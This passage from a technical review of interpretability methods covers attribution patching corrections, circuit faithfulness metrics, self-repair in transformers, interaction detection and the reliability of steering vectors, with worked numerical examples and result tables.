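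The method raised the error by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5, and it had no clear benefit for subject-verb agreement. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they measured heads on the prompts where the estimated effects were largest. For example, if a head's estimate is 0.5 too high on the fifth of prompts where it is large and correct on the rest, its average error is 0.1. A correction based only on the prompts with large estimates would be 0.5, which would leave the average 0.4 too low. A correction reduces the error only if it has the right sign and is less than twice as large as the error.

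Guided-AP can also work on a single prompt. It patches 64 neurons chosen to represent the whole layer and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the median error of those 64. It then uses 192 more patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17% to 26% less error than spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. Basing the shift on the neurons with the largest estimates, rather than on a representative set, increased the error in eight of nine tests. There was little error to correct, since the uncorrected errors for neurons added up to less than 2% of their total effect.

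### Replacing the gradient

Some methods replace the gradient with a different coefficient, but they do not all estimate the same quantity. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) is designed to predict the effects of single patches more accurately. It freezes the divisor in normalization steps and the gate inside activation functions, much as Golden did to obtain an exact matrix for each input.

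Freezing gave x² a slope of 3 at x = 3 instead of the true 6, but the frozen slope can predict a large change more accurately. When x goes from 3 to 0, x² falls by 9. The frozen slope predicts exactly that, while the true slope predicts a fall of 18. The true slope is more accurate for a smaller step. When x goes from 3 to 2, x² falls by 5, and the true slope predicts a fall of 6 while the frozen slope predicts a fall of 3.

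Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with exact patches on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task. The table gives correlations with the exact effects for some of the models.

| Model | MLP outputs, gradient | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, gradient | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
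| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP takes no more compute than attribution patching, and its advantage on GPT-2's MLP outputs is very large. The gains for attention are usually smaller. Qwen2-7B is the largest model tested and has the weakest results, so it is unclear how well RelP works on larger models.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, instead designed GIM to estimate what happens when several interacting components change together. In their example, an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing either of the first two positions moves all the weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Removing both lowers the output to 0.

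A near-zero gradient is correct for each of these positions on its own, and an exact patch would also show almost no effect. GIM still assigns them attribution because together they determine the output. In the backward pass, it computes the softmax as if the weights were more evenly spread, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. It also freezes the normalization divisor and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

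Integrated gradients come in two versions. One moves a single component along its path while the others stay fixed, which estimates the effect of patching that component alone. The other moves all the components together, which takes far fewer runs but includes a share of the interactions between components in each component's score.

| Method | What its scores estimate |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching, AtP*, RelP | The effect of patching one component |
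| Integrated gradients, one component at a time | The same effect, exact in the limit of many steps |
| Integrated gradients, all components together | Each component's share of a joint change |
| GIM | A component's importance when others that could replace it also change |

This difference explains why GIM did badly when Zhang and Wang compared it with single patches. On the name task in GPT-2, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching, and it was significantly worse on 12 of 13 tasks. But in the same paper's comparison on the heads of Pythia-410M, GIM's error was 2.6% and attribution patching's was 4.4%. The first result concerns the five components with the largest effects, so GIM may give better estimates for ordinary heads but worse ones for the most important components.

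### The right order and the right size

Suppose three heads have exact effects of 10, 5 and 1, and a method estimates 5, 2.5 and 0.5. The estimates rank the heads correctly and correlate perfectly with the exact effects, but each is half the correct size. They are good enough for choosing which heads to patch, but not for predicting how much a patch will change the output or for adding up effects. The correlations for RelP therefore don't show whether its estimates are the right size.

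Correcting the sizes hardly changed the overall ranking of heads. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Zhang and Wang report values from 0.35 to 0.72 for attribution patching, so between 68% and 86% of pairs of heads were in the right order. On the name task in GPT-2, a single correction reduced the error in size by a third, but tau only moved from 0.568 to 0.567.

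A correction can still matter for individual heads. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 detects repeated words and has the seventh-largest exact effect on the name task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates this effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 heads would miss it. One correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, above the threshold of 0.3.

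Estimates of effect size can also improve while the ranking of heads gets worse. In one test with Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues used a variant of their method that learns from curvature which heads to patch. It reduced the average error by 11%, but the share of the ten most important heads that it found fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

### Results on the MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a shared benchmark for methods that find circuits. It covers the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each method scores the model's edges, and the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges and patches the rest.

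A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's behavior that it preserves. If the right answer leads by 4 logits in the intact model, by 0 in the fully patched model and by 3 in the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark computes two scores over circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The performance score is the average faithfulness (higher is better), and the distance score is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 (lower is better).

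Mueller and colleagues found that the best performers were attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to keep by optimization. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable. Edin and colleagues report that GIM outperformed the methods in the original benchmark.

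In their own test, Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching, integrated gradients with all components moving together, and their five-step correction calculated for each edge separately. They did not include GIM.

| Model and task | Performance: attribution patching | Performance: integrated gradients | Performance: five steps | Distance: attribution patching | Distance: integrated gradients | Distance: five steps |
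|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, simple multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, simple multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

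A performance score above 1 means that the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the intact model does, because the method has left out edges that work against that answer. A score of 2.24 is therefore good if the goal is to find edges that support a behavior, but circuits that exaggerate the behavior this much do not reproduce the model. The distance score penalizes such exaggeration. Zhang and Wang calculated it on separate circuits, selecting edges by the absolute size of their effects so that opposing edges could be included.

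The five-step correction does best on both scores in five of the six cases. The exception is the name task in Gemma-2-2B, where integrated gradients have a much higher performance score and plain attribution patching has the lowest distance. The corrected scores estimate the effect of changing each edge alone, but the benchmark patches thousands of edges at once, so more accurate estimates do not necessarily produce a better circuit.

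## Experiments that change several components at once

Even when every patch is exact, adding up the effects of several patches can give the wrong answer for a joint change. Suppose a model's output is 10 while components A and B both work, and falls to 0 when either fails. Disabling each component alone lowers the output by 10, so the two effects add up to a drop of 20, but disabling both lowers it by only 10.

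| Case | Remove A | Remove B | Sum | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: the output needs both | −10 | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| OR: the output needs only one | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Adding the separate effects counts the same loss twice in the AND case and misses it in the OR case, where someone who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. The errors swap if the experiment starts with both components off and turns them on. The separate effects are then 0 and 0 for AND, and 10 and 10 for OR, while the joint effect is 10 in both cases. The off-diagonal Hessian terms measure such interactions for small changes, but removing a component is usually a large change.

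### Self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes an OR case in how GPT-2 Small performs the name task, in which "Mary" should complete a sentence about John giving Mary a drink. The researchers found three "name mover" heads that attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They removed all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads now supplied the name. The researchers called the eight most influential of these "backup name movers".

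This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a removed one. Wang and colleagues suspected it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that the network does not depend on any single one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it.

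McGrath and colleagues tested a model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's output from another prompt and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer might also break later ones. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

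Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more after the removal. The rest came from feed-forward blocks that normally lower the top answer's logit, and lowered it less once the removed layer was no longer raising it. Both mechanisms stop the separate effects from adding up, but in different ways. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit. A backup component adds 0.7 only if the head is missing, while an eraser component always subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds.

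| Second component | Remove the head | Remove the second component | Sum | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 |
| Eraser | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |

Removing the head alone gives the same result in both cases. With the eraser, the sum has the wrong sign, although the eraser's output is exactly proportional to the head's. Summation can therefore fail in a network with no curvature when one component depends on another.

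In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models in several families, running many of the models on a million tokens of ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit and the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, self-repair appeared in many later heads of every model. It was partial on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

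Part of the repair comes from the final normalization step, without any backup components. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so this step scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head causes normalization to multiply the remaining 9.5 by 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31, to 9.69, instead of by 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model into states that no real input produces.

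*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in unaltered models, based on comparing what neighboring layers add to the stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output partly reversed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output often pointed in the direction of the missing one. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, so it cannot be the only source of self-repair.

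### Three tests for a circuit

Self-repair makes it hard to tell whether a circuit includes everything the model uses for a task. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests, based on the average margin by which the right name outscores the wrong one.

The first is faithfulness, which the MIB benchmark also uses. Their circuit of 26 heads had an average lead of 3.10, which is 87% of the model's 3.56.

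Completeness requires the circuit and the model to still behave similarly when the same components are removed from both. Suppose a model has two parallel mechanisms, either of which produces the right answer. A circuit with only the first is perfectly faithful. Removing that mechanism from both leaves the circuit empty, while the model still produces the right answer through the second, so the circuit is incomplete.

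Minimality requires every component to matter in at least one situation. If a circuit contains two mechanisms that can each do the same job, removing a component from the first changes nothing as long as the second works. To show that the component matters, one has to remove the second mechanism first.

A full test of completeness would try every subset of the circuit, but its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same function, and the circuit stayed close to the model in all of these tests. They then searched for the worst subset by adding one component at a time, and found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire lead. The heads in these subsets came from several groups, with no obvious explanation.

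A simpler circuit left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit. Its logit lead for the right name over the wrong one was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But it matched the model much less closely than the full circuit did when random subsets or groups of heads were removed from both circuit and model. Faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit would predict the effect of further changes to the model.

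### Scores that depend on the method of removal

Faithfulness also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the name circuit with other reasonable methods. They removed connections instead of whole heads, used activations from single prompts instead of averages, or ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. A score below 0% means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

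The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the right name leads by 4 and 1 in the model on two prompts, and by 2 on both in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues found that the two methods also gave different results for the real circuit. They found a wide spread between prompts too, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

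Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer with a known algorithm to show why there may be no single correct score. The model calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of the same length. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input of that length changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros destroys the positional information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under the second test. Miller and colleagues conclude that the removal method partly defines the task. A claim that a circuit performs a task is therefore incomplete without specifying the removal method.

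### Different circuits for the same behavior

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studies how much discovered circuits change with the data and settings. It mainly uses EAP-IG, which scores connections by combining attribution patching with integrated gradients, and applies it to GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

They also calculated exact effects for every connection in GPT-2 Small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, but it often exceeded the mean when the effects were estimated with plain attribution patching. Much of the instability therefore comes from the approximation, though some would remain with exact measurements.

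To test the effect of the data, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from each set of prompts and searched for a circuit in each sample. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.561, so two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. With paraphrased prompts, the average was 0.799, or about 89 shared connections. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

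Changing the settings could have a much larger effect, but the lowest highlighted overlap, 0.071, is weak evidence for this. It comes from the name task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, where the two circuits had six and nine connections and shared one. The larger circuit disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, and two circuits that both fail at a task would not necessarily share many connections.

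The year task in the same model gives better evidence. One combination of settings produced a circuit of 10 connections and another produced one of 28. Each circuit agreed with the model on about 80% of prompts, yet they shared only three connections. We would expect this if the model had several partly interchangeable routes to the answer, as in the OR case, though Méloux and colleagues caution that noise could also explain some of the variation.

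### Searching for interactions directly

One can try to measure interactions instead of adding separate effects and hoping the interactions are small. Integrated Hessians does this for pairs of variables by applying integrated gradients a second time, to the credit each variable received the first time. For M(a, b) = a + b + ab, with both variables going from 0 to 1, a's credit is a + ab/2. Applying the method again assigns ab/4 of that to b. Starting from b gives another ab/4, so the pair receives 0.5 in total. The interaction found by changing both variables is 1, and the method leaves the other half in the variables' own scores. Like integrated gradients, it divides up the output exactly but does not directly predict the effect of an intervention.

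*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for larger groups by masking parts of the input. In its example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score one word at a time give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, but miss that the positive meaning comes from the two words together.

SPEX writes the model's output as a sum with one term for each possible group of inputs. The coefficient of a group T is

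F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

where n is the number of inputs and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. For the pair A and B in the opening examples, the AND coefficient is (0 − 0 − 0 + 10)/4 = 2.5, and the OR coefficient is (0 − 10 − 10 + 10)/4 = −2.5. The sign therefore distinguishes inputs that need each other from inputs that can replace each other.

With 100 inputs, there are about 79 million groups of up to five. SPEX avoids testing them all by assuming that only a few have large coefficients. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover a message from a noisy signal, so that the pattern of outputs identifies the important groups. SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs and works with up to about 1,000 inputs. In tests on film reviews and questions about long texts, it predicted the model's output on randomly masked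 inputs up to 20% better than methods that score inputs separately.

Most of the interactions that Kang and colleagues found involved fewer than five inputs, but their settings make groups much larger than five hard to detect. The result is therefore better evidence that small interactions matter than that large ones are absent.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also using the fact that when a large group has a strong interaction, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In two tests, they removed one member at a time from the groups with the largest coefficients, and more than 80% of the resulting groups also had some of the largest coefficients. Decision trees learn this structure well, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to imitate the model's outputs and reads the interactions from the trees. It works less well when a strong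 interaction has no weaker ones inside it, as with XOR, where neither input has any average effect alone.

These interactions describe one prompt, so another prompt needs a new search. Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads, using accuracy over many history questions as the output. They switched off different combinations of heads in groups of three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. The model stayed more accurate when they used interactions to choose which heads to remove than when they scored each head separately.

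Some of these interactions may come from measuring accuracy. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and two heads each supply 2 of them. Removing either head leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers correctly. Removing both puts the right answer 1 logit behind, so the model answers wrongly. The effects on the logits add up exactly, but the effects on accuracy look like the OR case.

### Adding steering vectors

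Adding two steering vectors, for example to make a model both concise and expert, also works as intended only if their effects add. The effects may not add if the vectors overlap or if later layers respond to them jointly.

When two steering vectors are not orthogonal, adding one changes how far the activation moves along the other. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured steering vectors for five tones in layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine similarity was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If each vector has length 1, adding the first pair moves the activation only 0.55 along each vector's direction, and adding the second pair moves it 1.46.

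Unequal lengths make this worse. In a separate set of personality traits, the longest vector in layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors with lengths of 2.8 and 1 had a cosine of −0.45, adding both would move the activation by 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26 along the shorter vector's direction, pushing the model away from the shorter vector's trait.

None of this is an interaction in the sense of the AND and OR cases, because the "concise" vector would also reduce expertise in a perfectly linear network, and anyone who measured its effect on both traits could predict the result of adding the vectors. To separate such side effects from interactions, one would measure the effect of each vector on every trait, add the effects, and compare the total with the result of applying the vectors together. Any difference is an interaction, which can occur even if the vectors are at right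 angles.

ORBIT replaces addition with rotation. It finds the space spanned by the traits' directions and rotates the part of the activation inside that space toward a combined target, without changing that part's length. It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It corrects only for traits that the current token's activation opposes, and an optional step adds a small push toward those traits.

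Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT to adding vectors on traits such as humor, empathy and deception. They made the added vectors as strong as possible while keeping the text coherent. Another language model then scored each response from 0 to 10 on how strongly it showed the intended traits.

| Model | Traits steered | No steering | Added vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 1.43 | 2.69 | 3.99 |
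| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 | 1.29 | 2.89 | 3.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 | 1.66 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1.40 | 2.20 | 2.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |

ORBIT is already ahead with one trait, when no second vector can interfere, so cancellation cannot explain its whole advantage. Ghasemi and colleagues think the main reason is that a rotation can be applied at every layer, while repeated additions build up and make the text incoherent. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the lead grows with several traits, as expected if the added vectors interfered with each other. But the growth could come from overlap, interactions in later layers or the limit on strength, and we cannot separate these causes using the scores.

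The results for the five tones were closer. With three tones at once, added vectors had slightly higher average scores than ORBIT in two of the three models, but their gains were uneven across tones. On a measure that is positive only if every intended tone improves, added vectors scored slightly below zero in all three models, while ORBIT stayed above zero, though only barely in Llama-3.2-3B.

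## How a model responds as an activation is pushed further

Patching changes a component by a fixed amount, but a steering vector has an adjustable strength, so researchers can increase it in steps and record the model's response at each one. The resulting curve shows how far a local linear explanation extends, because the slope at the start predicts the response only while the curve stays straight.

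### Building a steering vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, builds a steering vector for impatience from multiple-choice questions. One question offers $100 in a week as answer A or $10 now as answer B. The model processes the question once with B already filled in and once with A. Subtracting the second activation at the answer from the first gives one difference, and the steering vector s is the average over N such questions:

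s = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here a is the activation at a chosen layer, xᵢ is a question, and yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are the answers that do and don't show the behavior. Averaging the differences should cancel what is specific to each question. If two questions give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0). The impatient answer is A in some questions and B in others, so the difference between the letters should mostly cancel too.

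To steer the model, researchers add λs to its activation on a new question, where λ is the strength. They then measure the lead, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the other answer.

### What a straight response curve would mean

If all the layers after the steered one were linear, the lead would be m(λ) = m(0) + λ(g·s), where g is the lead's gradient. Questions whose desired answer is B would all share the same g, so their lines would have the same slope. For questions whose desired answer is A, g and the slope would have the opposite sign, so a vector that raised the lead in one group would lower it in the other. If the lines were straight but had different slopes, extending each line would correctly predict the lead on that question, but no single slope would describe all the questions.

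*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the lead at seven steering strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5. It defined steerability as the slope of the straight line that best fits the results. This slope can differ greatly from the slope at λ = 0. If steering changed the lead by λ³, the slope at λ = 0 would be 0, but the steerability would be 1.75.

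A straight average curve is also weak evidence that the individual curves are straight. Suppose the leads on ten questions each jump by 1 logit, the first at a strength of 0.1, the second at 0.2, and so on up to 1. None of these leads responds linearly, but the average lead rises in a nearly straight line from 0 to 1 logit.

### Questions on which steering backfires

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Steerability varied widely between questions about the same behavior. In several datasets, it was negative for almost half of the questions, so the vector meant to encourage a behavior made it less likely. They call this anti-steerability.

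The answer format explained part of the variation. Steering worked better when the desired answer was B on a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was A on one about self-awareness, even though both letters appeared equally often in the training questions. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts still tended to work after the researchers added new instructions, but their effects were weaker on average.

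Braun compared the lead at a strength of 1 with the lead without steering on 36 of these datasets, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering lowered the lead on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on how the training prompts were written. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. On the six most steerable datasets, steering raised the lead by an average of 2.12 to 3.15 logits, which multiplies the odds of the desired answer by 8 to 23. On the six least steerable, it lowered the lead on about half of the questions.

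Two measurements of the training activations predicted these results. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. The other is separability, the distance between the two groups' means along the steering direction, divided by their typical spread along it. If the means are 2 apart and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, the separability is 4. If both have a standard deviation of 2, it is 1, and the groups overlap heavily. Higher values of either measurement went with larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

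When the differences disagree, they partly cancel, which also makes the steering vector shorter. On the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the vector, and on the least steerable they were more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines with the vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. A strength of 1 is therefore a smaller push on the less steerable datasets, which may account for some of their weaker effects but does not explain why half of the questions moved the wrong way.

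Braun concludes that a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents some behaviors. As evidence, he reports that the same datasets tended to remain hard to steer across seven ways of writing the training prompts, even though the resulting vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. He also found that trained classifiers could fully separate the two groups of activations even on a dataset that was hard to steer. This result is only weak evidence that the behavior is linearly readable, because a flat boundary can separate almost any labeling of 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions. The study covers one model and shows only correlations, so we do not know whether increasing directional agreement would make steering more reliable.

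### Response curves at higher strengths

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) plots the model's response against steering strength and concludes that the relationship is not linear. It therefore argues against comparing settings by the ratio of their slopes, because that ratio changes with strength and becomes uninformative as the response nears its ceiling.

Suppose steering with strength λ changes a behavior by 10(1 − e^(−λ)) points in chat and by 10(1 − e^(−λ/2)) points when the model acts as an agent. At a strength of 0.1, the effect in chat is almost twice as large. At a strength of 5, both effects are close to the ceiling of 10 and their ratio is only 1.08. At every strength, producing the same effect takes exactly twice as much steering when the model acts as an agent as it does in chat. The paper therefore compares the strengths needed to produce a given response.

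*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that five traits responded to stronger steering in three ways. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with steering strength until the model's behavior suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse, while high strengths produced a new, stable pattern of behavior. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration suppressed the model's habit of asking the user without replacing it with another action. A slope measured at low strength would not have predicted the collapse or the new pattern.

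The paper argues that the direction of a push matters as well as its size, because the autonomy vector still worked at a strength of 3 and the deference vector did not. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so this comparison does not separate the effect of direction from the effect of size.

### Activation plateaus

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations gradually from one prompt's value to another's. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" at the end. They recorded the activations A and B at the last word, after the first layer. Then they ran the first prompt again with its activation moved a fraction α of the way from A to B, and measured the change in the final layer's output F:

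d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

If the later layers were linear, d would rise in a straight line. For this pair, it stayed nearly flat, jumped, and then flattened again. The flat stretch around a real activation is called an activation plateau. The curve between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" was close to a straight line.

Curves from untrained models were also nearly straight. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

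They suggest that each plateau corresponds to a meaning, but the last token may matter more. In their larger sample, pairs of passages with nearly straight curves consistently ended in the same token, even when they had little else in common, and pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. The activations had passed through only one layer, so they may have contained little information about the rest of the passage.

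Plateaus are a serious problem for extending a local explanation because the slope at the start can be close to zero even when a larger push has a large effect. Suppose that the response to a push of size x is 10/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))), which rises from almost 0 at x = 0 to almost 10 at x = 1, with most of the rise near x = 0.5. The slope at x = 0 is 0.009, so the linear prediction for the change from x = 0 to x = 1 is 0.009, while the true change is about 10. Including the curvature at x = 0 raises the prediction only to 0.1. Attribution patching fails in the same way when attention is saturated.

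In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) pushed activations in GPT-2 Small in steps of length 0.5. A typical activation had a length of about 56. The response was steepest at step 41 on average when they pushed toward another real activation, and at step 52 when they pushed toward a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

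Plateaus were flatter around real activations than around synthetic ones built from sparse autoencoder features. Patching and steering can create activations that no prompt would produce, so a slope measured before the intervention may understate how sensitive the model is afterwards.

### Why linear regions may be the wrong unit

In a network that uses only ReLUs, a gradient is exact within one linear region, so counting regions could help estimate how far a local explanation extends. Janiak and colleagues compared their plateaus with a related count in Qwen2-0.5B, the number of gates in the last layer's feed-forward block that had opposite signs at the two ends of the path. Typically hundreds or thousands of gates did, while the output usually crossed only one sharp boundary. The model's gates are smooth, so a sign change marks where a ReLU would switch rather than the edge of an exactly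 linear region.

A boundary between linear regions only changes the slope, and the change can be tiny. If a function's slope alternates between 0.01 and −0.01 on a thousand pieces, each 0.001 wide, its output never moves by more than 0.00001. The function is nearly constant despite its many pieces, while a single steep piece could change the output by 10. To judge how far a local explanation extends, we therefore need to know how much the output changes along the path, which we can't learn from counting regions.

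The evidence that plateaus span many regions is indirect, because Janiak and colleagues did not measure the size of plateaus or regions. We can also infer little about what happens beyond a plateau's edge from knowing that an activation lies on the plateau.

### A test for error correction

Plateaus could be a sign of error correction. According to the theory of superposition, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. Each active feature then adds small unwanted amounts along the directions of others. To compute with these features, a network would have to suppress those amounts while still responding to the features that are active.

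Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, test one consequence of this theory, that a model should respond more to a push along a single feature than to one along a mixture of features. They rotate an activation a by an angle θ toward a unit vector u at right angles to it:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

The rotation is norm-matched, meaning it keeps the activation's length the same, so changes in length cannot affect the result. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation angle that moves activations near the end of the model by more than a set threshold.

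For two directions at right angles, let the plateau-breaking angles be θ₁ and θ₂. A mixture with weights cos φ and sin φ breaks the plateau at an angle θ that the researchers fit with

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ are equal. If p is 2, an even mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone. If p is 2.4, sin θ must be about 6% larger for the mixture than for either direction alone. If p is very large, sin θ must be about 41% larger, because the model responds only when the push along one of the two directions is big enough by itself.

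| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Mean differences between prompts with contrasting concepts | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 |
| Directions optimized to change later activations | 2.21 |
| Mean differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The mean differences came from contrasts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and they gave values of p above 2 in five other models too. When the researchers rotated these directions toward random ones, p fell steadily to 2. A value of 2 would be a problem for the theory because the response would then depend on a single matrix, which cannot favor more directions than the activation has dimensions.

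The controls are good evidence that these directions are special, but the effect is small. At typical values of p, mixtures have to be pushed only about 5% further. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true features may have higher values of p. In a small network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

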